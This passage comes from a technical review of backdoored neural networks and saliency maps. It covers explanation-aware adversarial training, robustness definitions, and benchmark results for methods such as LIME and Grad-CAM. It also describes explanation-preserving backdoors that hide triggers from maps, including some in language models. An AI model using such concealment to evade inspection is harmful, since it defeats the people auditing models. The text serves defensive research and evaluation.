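Adversarial training is the standard protection against adversarial examples. At each step, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Noppel's thesis extends this to explanations. The defender first looks for the most harmful perturbation within a limit ε:

δ* = argmax L_attack(x + δ, y; θ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

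L_attack measures how well a perturbation achieves the attacker's goal, which may concern the prediction, the explanation or both. In the simplest version, which Noppel calls X-PGD-AT, the defender then updates the parameters to reduce

CE(x + δ*, y; θ) + λ · dsim(h(x + δ*; θ), h(x; θ_orig))

The defender's loss has almost the same form as the loss for an explanation-preserving backdoor. Both train the model to give an altered picture the same explanation map that the original model gives the clean picture, but the defender trains it to output the correct label and the attacker trains it to output a false one.

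Noppel compared three common forms of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with versions of each that include explanations. PGD-AT trains directly on perturbed pictures. TRADES trains on clean pictures and penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and perturbed ones. MART puts extra weight on pictures the model gets wrong. All the tests used ResNet20, CIFAR-10 and Grad-CAM, with perturbations of at most 8/255.

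One test attack was designed to keep the prediction unchanged and turn the explanation map into a bright square. Noppel counted a map as fooled if its distance from the square was below 0.084, a threshold based on the judgements of seven annotators. This makes the success rate easier to interpret than if the researchers alone had chosen the threshold. The three ordinary methods reduced the success rate to 0%, although none of them used attacks against explanations in training.

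Including explanations mostly made the protection worse. With X-PGD-AT, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of the maps even when the defender had trained against prediction-preserving attacks. The explanation-aware version of MART also failed, but the TRADES version kept the success rate at 3% or less. When Noppel trained X-PGD-AT against attacks that changed the prediction, it resisted the square almost completely. Learning to resist changes in the prediction may smooth the network enough to stabilise Grad-CAM, whereas prediction-preserving examples give the label term little to correct.

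The explanation-aware versions also took about six times as long to train, at roughly 600 seconds per pass through the data instead of 91 to 96. Most of this time was spent searching for perturbations, which took 200 steps instead of 7. The explanation-aware versions' accuracy on clean pictures regularly exceeded 80%, which was better than that of the ordinary versions but well below the original models' 91.6% or more. Noppel concludes that ordinary adversarial training is the better defence overall.

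Noppel also criticises earlier methods that only require a clean picture and its perturbed version to have similar maps. A model that shows the same map for every picture would meet this requirement perfectly, but its explanations would be worthless. His versions avoid this by comparing the maps with those of the original model.

These results concern perturbed inputs to models trained by an honest defender. In the usual backdoor scenario, the attacker controls the training and would leave out this protection. A recipient could apply adversarial training to the finished model, but then θ_orig in the formula would be the manipulated model. That model might still be a usable reference, because its explanation maps for clean inputs look normal. The experiments do not show whether such fine-tuning would stop the model from responding to its trigger.

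The perturbations are also much smaller than a typical trigger. A limit of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by about 3% of its range, while a white square can change a dark pixel by almost the full range. A model can have stable explanations for every picture within that limit and still respond to the square.

### Why a stable explanation can still be false

Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the term "robustness" for several different properties of explanations. They describe each property as a limit on how much two maps may differ, together with a rule about which pairs of inputs the limit covers. Noppel's thesis gives three limits, where d is a distance between inputs or between maps:

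- **Lipschitz continuity:** d(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ K · d(x, x̃), so the maps may differ more when the inputs are further apart.
- **Similarity:** d(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ η, a fixed maximum.
- **Equivalence:** h(x) = h(x̃), apart from scaling.

The rule may cover only inputs within a distance ρ of each other, only inputs with the same predicted class, or only pairs that meet both conditions. Some combinations are too strict to be useful. For example, requiring equivalence for all inputs would force every input to have the same explanation. Some combinations also imply others. If Lipschitz continuity with constant K holds within a distance ρ, then similarity holds there with η = Kρ.

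Most practical definitions cover only nearby inputs, and a backdoor can satisfy them. In the constructed dual backdoor described earlier, the gradient without the trigger, at x1 = 3, x2 = 0 and t = 0, is (1, 0, 0), and it stays the same if each input changes by less than 0.25. With the trigger, at t = 1, the false gradient is (1, 5, 0), and it stays the same if each input changes by less than about 0.067. Both limits are larger than 8/255 (about 0.031), so the model meets even the equivalence requirement around both inputs.

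A formal guarantee would not expose the problem either. For a ReLU network, a defender can calculate a region around an input where the network is linear and the gradient is therefore constant. In the constructed model, this calculation would correctly certify that the false explanation is stable, but it would not show that x2 contributed nothing to the score.

If the requirement extended to inputs as far apart as a clean picture and its triggered version, it would also cover many pairs of unrelated pictures, whose explanations ought to differ. It would also help an explanation-preserving backdoor, which is meant to keep the map the same. Noppel notes that any of these robustness properties supports that goal.

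A defender could instead require the map to change whenever the predicted class changes. That would make an explanation-preserving attack harder, but it would help a dual attacker who only wants a different map, whatever it shows. Noppel leaves open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict.

### Using data to correct the explanation

Anders and colleagues proposed tangent space projection in 2020. Real pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they vary mainly in certain directions. The method estimates these directions from data and removes the parts of the explanation that point elsewhere. Noppel says the method should in principle also work against manipulated models, because the directions depend only on the data.

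In the constructed dual backdoor, the false explanation assigns a large slope to x2. The projection removes that slope, and with it the false evidence, only if x2 never varies in real data. An adaptive attacker would therefore choose false evidence that resembles normal variation, such as a common app permission or the head of a dog. The defender also needs trustworthy data, which someone who outsourced the training may have but someone who downloaded a finished model may not.

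## What backdoored networks can prove about an explanation method

Researchers also plant backdoors to test explanation methods. In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows exactly which pixels a decision depends on, so nobody can tell whether a saliency map is right. Researchers who planted the backdoor know that the trigger causes the decision on a triggered picture, so they can count how often a method's maps miss the trigger.

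Other tests have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a paradox: judging an explanation requires exact knowledge of the model's behaviour, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. A common substitute is to delete the pixels that a map marks as relevant and measure how far the model's score falls. But the altered images no longer resemble the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

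A test called ROAR therefore retrains the network on the damaged pictures, and many popular methods did no better on it than deleting pixels at random. Cai and colleagues attribute part of this result to the test itself. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest relevance first and leaves those with strongly negative relevance, which often lie on the object, so the retrained network can still recognise it. A planted trigger avoids both problems because the evaluator doesn't have to damage the picture or retrain the network for each method.

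### Seven methods on 36 networks

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted ordinary backdoors in 36 image models, using the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Half of the models had one target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, and these triggers differed in texture, colour or shape. The triggers appeared either in the bottom-right corner or at random positions.

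They tested plain gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and three related methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that passes back only positive signals. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by the Grad-CAM map, and feature ablation alters groups of pixels together. For each map, the researchers drew a box around the most salient region and calculated three measures:

- **Overlap** is the area that the box shares with the trigger, divided by the total area they cover.
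- **Recovering rate** is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly after the original pixels replace everything in the box.
- **Recovering difference** is the share of pixels that still differ from the original picture after this replacement.

The table shows the first two measures for VGG-16 with a trigger in the corner, for squares 20 and 60 pixels wide.

| Explanation method | Overlap, 20 / 60 pixels | Recovering rate, 20 / 60 pixels |
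|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.63 / 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.98 / 0.60 |

Larger triggers were mostly harder to find. On VGG-16, plain gradients marked only the edges of a large square, so its interior remained after the replacement and still caused the wrong prediction. Lin and colleagues see this as a problem for defences such as SentiNet and Februus. In one of their examples, a yellow square makes a model classify a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish, and the map highlights the hay, even though the model had not been trained to hide anything.

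Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME uncovers whole triggers. LIME had the best recovering rate for 14 of the 18 models with eight targets, but no method was consistently best on overlap. Their conclusion is too strong, because they also report that Grad-CAM's region completely covered the trigger on ResNet-50.

The recovering rate favours large boxes. A method that marked the entire picture would restore it completely and get a perfect recovering difference, so only overlap falls when a box is too big. For triggers of different shapes in the corner on VGG-16, LIME had a recovering rate of 1.00 and an overlap of 0.18. If its boxes contained the whole trigger, they were typically more than five times the trigger's size.

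### How the scoring changes the ranking

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, repeated the test with different scoring. They took as many top pixels as the trigger contains, instead of using a brightness threshold, and compared them directly with the trigger instead of drawing a box. They also used absolute gradient values for all the methods, while Lin and colleagues had done so for only some.

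Ya and colleagues also question whether the trigger is the right standard for scoring explanations. A network trained with a white square as its trigger may respond to only one corner of the square, so a map that marks only that corner would be correct but get a low score. They searched their backdoored networks for other patterns that activate the backdoor and found many that were far from the original trigger and worked even better.

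To make the trigger a more reliable answer key, they trained networks that respond to little else. Each training step first searches for a small, effective pattern T′ that barely overlaps with the planted trigger T, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce, in simplified form,

CE(x, y; θ) + λ₁ · CE(x ⊕ T, t; θ) − λ₂ · CE(x ⊕ T′, t; θ)

The first two terms train the network on the normal task and the backdoor to target class t. The third term is subtracted, which rewards the network for not assigning pictures with T′ to t. On CIFAR-10, the share of effective patterns that overlapped sufficiently with the planted trigger rose from 42% to 100% in one of three searches, but the network's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.7% to 78.3%.

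The table gives each method's average rank by overlap, where 1 is best, with CIFAR-10 first and German traffic signs second.

| Explanation method | Original scoring | Revised scoring | Revised scoring, restricted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 5.25 / 2.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 / 3.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 6.50 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 6.00 |
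| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 / 3.75 | 4.50 / 5.00 | 5.00 / 6.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 2.25 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| LIME | 6.25 / 6.50 | 1.00 / 1.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The new scoring moved LIME from joint last to first. Restricting the trigger after that hardly changed the ranking, so the scoring rules mattered far more in this test than the stray triggers did. Ya and colleagues take the agreement between the two datasets as a sign that the final ranking is reliable, but this is weak evidence because a test with a consistent bias would produce the same agreement.

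There are reasons to suspect such a bias. LIME scores whole segments of a picture, and a high-contrast patch probably forms its own segment, which would give LIME nearly perfect overlap. Grad-CAM's overlap was close to zero in all eight tests with the revised scoring, although Noppel and colleagues measured 0.706 for an ordinary backdoor on similar pictures. Its coarse map can highlight the right corner while the few brightest pixels fall just beside a tiny trigger. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the same overlap scores to three decimal places in all eight tests, which is unlikely for two different calculations and may indicate a software error.

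A conspicuous trigger also makes it hard to tell whether a method has found the cause of a decision or just an odd-looking patch. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanation methods gave similar results for normally trained models and models trained on randomised labels. A useful control would be to add the same patch to a clean model's input pictures and check the explanation map, which should mostly not highlight the patch if the method is correct.

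### Testing explanations that are not heat maps

A planted backdoor can also test explanations that identify the training examples responsible for a prediction, because the evaluator knows which examples are poisoned. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gives each CIFAR-10 class its own small trigger and 50 poisoned training pictures. Its proposed method retrieved the responsible pictures almost perfectly.

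*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a control that image tests often lack, which is a set of training examples that contain the trigger but are harmless. They are harmless because the backdoor, in a language model, needs both the trigger and a certain kind of prompt. A method that looks for examples with similar internal representations picked these harmless examples about twice as often as random selection did. TracIn, a gradient-based method, did much better when it traced the score of the answer. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, which confirms that those examples included the cause of the backdoor.

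Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a representation of the trigger inside the network. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update. The researchers subtracted the activations for each clean picture from those for its triggered version and averaged the differences to get a direction r in activation space that should represent the trigger.

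They then tested whether the network uses this direction. Adding r to the activations of clean pictures sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class, on average across 33 models. They also removed the direction from the weight matrices W that write to the network's internal representation, with r scaled to length 1:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

This reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear exception was on CIFAR-100, with a pattern blended over the whole picture. These interventions are stronger evidence than a map that overlaps with a patch, because they change the supposed cause and measure the effect. But finding r requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues do not offer the method as a defence. The backdoors were also ordinary and had not been trained to conceal such a direction.

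### From a test result to a clean-looking map

A defender who uses these results to screen inputs assumes that the explanation method highlights ordinary triggers and that an unknown backdoor will resemble an ordinary one. If both assumptions are true, an explanation map with nothing odd in it is evidence that the input is clean.

The evidence for the first premise is good for LIME on small, high-contrast patches but poor for several methods on large ones. Studies of language models add some support. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes trigger words that draw a backdoored model's attention away from the rest of the text. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on the trigger "cf" in an ordinary backdoor.

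Explanation-aware backdoors violate the second premise. The trigger may be the same white square, but the attacker has chosen the model's parameters so that the explanation map does not show it. We therefore cannot use the method's success on ordinary backdoors to estimate how often it would find this one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a map looks normal for 95% of clean inputs and for 5% of inputs with an ordinary trigger. A normal map then multiplies the odds that the input is clean by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If a share q of triggered inputs comes from explanation-preserving backdoors, whose maps look normal as often as clean ones, the factor becomes

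0.95 / (0.05 · (1 − q) + 0.95 · q)

At q = 0.2 it is about 4, and at q = 1 it is 1, so the map provides no evidence. No benchmark can supply q, because q depends on who is attacking. q would also tend to rise if many defenders relied on maps, and attackers could use a published ranking to choose which methods to train against.

The test result still supports some narrower conclusions. A method that misses ordinary triggers is a poor choice for finding hidden ones, so the benchmark can rule methods out. A method that passes can find a visible cause if nobody has trained the model to alter its explanations. When a map highlights a suspicious patch, the defender can test that patch on other pictures, as SentiNet does, but this check isn't possible when the map highlights nothing unusual.

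### Whether a deceived map is false

If we mark a map wrong because it misses the trigger, we assume that it was supposed to show the cause of the decision. One could object that a gradient measures only local sensitivity, and does so correctly, so the user asked the wrong question. The opposing view is that an explanation fails if it omits the cause of the decision, even if its numbers are accurate.

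In the constructed example, the trigger changes the prediction from class A to class B, but the gradient stays entirely on the feature x1. The gradient map correctly shows the model's sensitivity, but the user wants to know why the model chose class B. The map omits the trigger's role in that choice, which would have exposed the attack.

The same applies to the version with planted evidence, where x2 is the brightest feature. The derivative is correct, but the claim that x2 is the reason for the decision is false.

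Even without an attacker, two explanation maps can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Cai and colleagues show that a feature can raise the raw score for a class and still lower its probability. If "dog" and "cat" start with equal scores and a feature adds 1 to "dog" and 2 to "cat", the probability of "dog" falls from 50% to 27%. A map of the raw score would count the feature in favour of "dog", and a map of the probability would count it against.

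This defence works less well for Grad-CAM, because its users take a bright area over the dog's head to mean that the model used the dog's head. If the signal came from a patch in the corner, the activation is real but the highlighted location is wrong.

For checking inputs, the second view is the better standard. An explanation-preserving backdoor produces the same map with and without the trigger, so the user cannot tell from the map that sensitivity was the wrong thing to ask about. Applying this standard requires identifying the cause carefully. Ya and colleagues found that the cause may be only part of the patch, in which case a map that omits the rest has not failed.

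### Where maps remain useful

Saliency maps can still be useful for finding errors that nobody trained the model to hide, such as the horse classifier's reliance on the photographer's watermark. A developer who looks for such shortcuts in a model trained in-house can reasonably expect unknown errors to resemble known ones.

Maps can also help against ordinary backdoors. Many attackers can only poison training data, and the attempt to plant an explanation-aware backdoor that way was unstable. So a company that uses pictures from the web but controls its own training has some reason to trust the second premise, as long as attackers cannot also obtain the finished model and perturb their inputs. Checking the maps takes little compute compared with training, and it forces an attacker to do more work.

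Attribution can also support repairs. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses it to decide how to correct models with ordinary backdoors. One test corrects a model using a single triggered picture, then checks whether triggers in other positions still work. A developer can verify such a repair by measuring the attack success rate again, without having to trust the attribution map.

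### What a harder benchmark would contain

A benchmark for hostile settings would have to include explanation-aware backdoors. In dual and explanation-preserving attacks, the correct explanation still highlights the trigger, because the trigger causes the prediction. In a prediction-preserving attack, the trigger changes only the explanation map, so a map that highlights it would be wrong. For that case, the evaluator could plant one pattern that determines the class and another that redirects the explanation, then check whether the method still finds the first.

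It would also need triggers without a fixed location. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* responds to the length of a text. Integrated gradients shifted towards the words around and after the length limit, although none of those words is the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* treats this shift as a clue and uses controlled changes to the input to establish the cause. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests its detector on seven existing attacks, including some that warp the whole image or vary the pattern from image to image. Such cases cannot be scored by overlap with a patch, but they could be scored by interventions like those of Karayalçin and colleagues.

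The attackers should submit their models before they learn which explanation methods the evaluator will use. The evaluator should then report results separately for methods the attackers trained against and methods they did not, to show how much protection comes from keeping the choice of methods secret. This separation matters because backdoors transferred poorly from gradients to Grad-CAM but much better from Grad-CAM to relevance propagation.

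In another round, the attackers should know the complete check, including its thresholds, and be able to train against it. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) take a step in this direction in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* by varying how they plant backdoors, because high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to backdoors in the wild. Every round would also need clean models and harmless patches, since a method that flags every picture would otherwise get a perfect score.

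*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures how well backdoors hide in the input, in the network's internal features and in its parameters. Researchers can add new measures to the paper's software without rebuilding the attacks, so they could add one for how well a backdoor hides in the explanation.
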